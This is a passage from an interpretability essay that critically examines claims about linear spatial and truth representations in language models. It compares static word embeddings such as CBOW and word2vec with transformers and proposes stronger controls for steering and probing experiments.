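Tehenan, Moya and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models*, made a similar claim about ordinary language, using a much more direct intervention. They gave Llama-3.2-3B sentences such as "The cup is above the table" and found directions in its activations for six spatial relations. When they added one of these directions just before the model answered a question about an object's position, it gave the corresponding answer in 74% of cases. The rate was 100% for *above*, *below* and *left*, 79% for *right*, 62% for *in front* and 5% for *behind*.

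But the sentences contain the relation words, and the test checks whether the answer contains the intended one. A direction that only makes the word *above* more likely would therefore pass. The experiment shows that the direction affects the answer, but it doesn't show that the model uses a layout of the objects.

The geometric evidence has a similar weakness. The vector for "diagonally above and right" had a cosine of 0.99 with the sum of the vectors for *above* and *right* in a two-dimensional subspace, 0.88 in three dimensions, and only 0.39 in the full activation space. If the diagonal sentences name both directions, averaged word vectors would also show this kind of addition, because an average is a sum divided by a constant. Tehenan and colleagues' main results include no static baseline to measure how much of the pattern averaging explains.

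A better control would compare "The cup is above the table" with "The table is above the cup", whose word vectors have the same average. A better intervention would follow the Othello experiment and measure an indirect consequence. If the cup is left of the table and the book is left of the cup, moving the cup far to the right should change the model's predictions about where the book is relative to the table.

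### The next simplest model

Linear probes can separate true statements from false ones in many language models. Word2vec has some of the information this requires, since it scores *France* and *Paris* higher as a pair than *France* and *Berlin*. But a linear probe on averaged vectors can't use that score. The true pairs *France–Paris* and *Germany–Berlin* contain the same four words as the false pairs *France–Berlin* and *Germany–Paris*, so the argument about *happy* and *sad* applies again. Telling the true pairs from the false ones requires comparing the two words in each sentence.

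*Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models* (Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues, 2025) shows how a transformer with one attention layer and a normalization step can do this. Each training sequence consists of two subject-attribute pairs, such as *France Paris Germany Berlin*. Both attributes are correct with a fixed probability, and otherwise both are random. A model that notices an error in the first pair can therefore avoid being too confident about the second attribute. With very many possible attributes, this lowers the loss by one bit per sequence if half the sequences are true, and by 0.08 bits if 99% are.

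Attention adds together a transformed version of each word. In the trained model, *France* contributes roughly −*France* + *Paris*, while *Paris* contributes +*France* − *Paris*. (*France* stands here for a direction used for inputs and *Paris* for one used for predictions.) For a true pair, everything cancels. For *France–Berlin* the sum is

−*France* + *Germany* + *Paris* − *Berlin*,

which has length 2 if each part has length 1 and they are perpendicular.

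The false pair has a longer vector, but its direction differs from one falsehood to the next, so a linear probe cannot detect it. Normalization solves this by dividing the whole activation by its length. Suppose the activation also has a fixed part of length 1. A true pair leaves the total length at 1, so the fixed part stays at 1. A false pair raises the total length to √5, so the fixed part shrinks to 0.45, and a linear probe can detect the difference. Ravfogel and colleagues proved that, without normalization, true and false pairs are not linearly separable at the attribute in their simplified model. In a version that also learned its embeddings and attention, a classifier using either the input embeddings or the activations just before normalization did no better than always giving the same answer.

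Normalization also explains how the model uses the signal. After a true statement the length is smaller, so dividing by it makes the scores for the next attribute larger and the model more confident.

Training had two phases. When 99% of the training sequences were true, the model memorized the facts within about 1,000 batches but began to separate true from false only after about 7,500. This order makes sense because a model cannot detect a wrong capital before it has learned the right one.

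Co-occurrence still drives the process, but here the pattern is that true statements tend to appear with other true statements, and false ones with false ones. To check for this in real text, Ravfogel and colleagues used news articles in which annotators had marked events as certain to have happened or certain not to have happened. About 2% of these events were marked as not having happened, and two such events appeared together in an article about twice as often as expected by chance. Word2vec cannot count this pattern directly, because the text contains no word that marks each statement as true or false.

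The link to large models is weaker. In Llama-3-8B, false sentences at the start of a prompt made a correct answer less likely, and adding the direction from false to true made it more likely again. That fits the theory, but a model that only imitates the style of its prompt might respond to false sentences the same way. Also, the true attribute in the artificial data is only the one most often paired with a subject. Ravfogel and colleagues call their model a proof of concept and don't expect large models to use exactly the same mechanism.

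### What a failure shows

When static vectors do worse than a transformer on a task that their design doesn't rule out, the transformer's use of context is only one possible reason. Differences in training data, vector length or window size could also be responsible.

The gap in training data between simple word embeddings and language models can be smaller than it seems. *Word meaning in minds and machines* (2020) analyses a CBOW model trained on 630 billion words, roughly a third of the 2 trillion tokens used for Llama-2. The difference in context window is harder to remove. If an article names a city's country in its first sentence and describes the city's harbour ten paragraphs later, a transformer may connect the country and the harbour, but word2vec never counts them as a pair.

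A matched comparison would use the same text, tokenization, vector length, context range and test. Ideally, it would also use the same training objective, so that the models would differ only in whether they process words in combination.

Wibisono and Wang came close with a synthetic corpus about countries, their capitals and their three-letter Olympic codes. A country's capital could appear anywhere in the sentence, but its code always came directly after the country. They trained CBOW and a five-layer transformer on this corpus, both with 100-dimensional vectors, and tested them on prompts with one to five examples.

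| Examples in the prompt | CBOW, capitals | Transformer, capitals | CBOW, codes | Transformer, codes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 81% | 0% | 15% | 100% |
| 2 | 82% | 15% | 38% | 77% |
| 3 | 78% | 34% | 59% | 78% |
| 4 | 73% | 22% | 71% | 97% |
| 5 | 65% | 7% | 79% | 99% |

The transformer does better than CBOW where word order is informative but much worse where it isn't. It has more context and capacity than CBOW and still fails on capitals, so a lower score doesn't always mean that a model lacks either. Wibisono and Wang attribute this failure to the lack of a consistent pattern in where the capitals appear.

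The training objectives still differ, which may explain part of the result. CBOW predicts a word from the words on both sides, so it learns the link between a country and its capital from every sentence that contains both. The transformer predicts each word only from the words before it, so it is trained to predict the capital from the country only when the capital comes later. A transformer trained to fill in missing words would be a fairer comparison.

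Comparisons within one architecture can be even more controlled. Adding only position information to the one-layer transformer raised its accuracy on *a b c a* from 30% to 100%. In the model of truth, the activations before and after normalization come from the same network on the same inputs. These comparisons can show what the simpler version lacks, which a comparison between GloVe and Llama-2 cannot do. Barenholtz's comparison of Llama-2's token embeddings with its later layers falls in between, because it stays within one model but adds many layers at once.

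### What a success shows

The success of a static model doesn't show that a transformer relies on the same associations. Wibisono and Wang say so about their own proof. In their table, CBOW could name capitals from co-occurrence, but a transformer trained on the same sentences mostly could not, so it had not learned the same information in a form it could use.

Similar geometry doesn't guarantee similar behaviour either. In the grid experiment, switching off the induction heads left the arrangement of words intact but removed most of the model's ability to predict the next step.

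A country's capital is not always its largest city, so Wibisono and Wang's test of Llama 2 on capital cities suggests a way to find out whether a transformer relies on associations. Given six examples, the model named the capital correctly for 96% of countries whose capital is also the largest city, but only 58% of the others. For US states, the figures were 84% and 69%.

One would expect this if the model relied partly on how often a city and a country occur together, since large cities appear in more text. But statements that a city is the capital are probably also rarer for small capitals, so a model that learned only from such statements might show the same gap. The wrong answers would help separate the two explanations. A model that relies on association should often name the country's largest city, whereas one that hasn't learned the fact should be less likely to favor that city over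 others.
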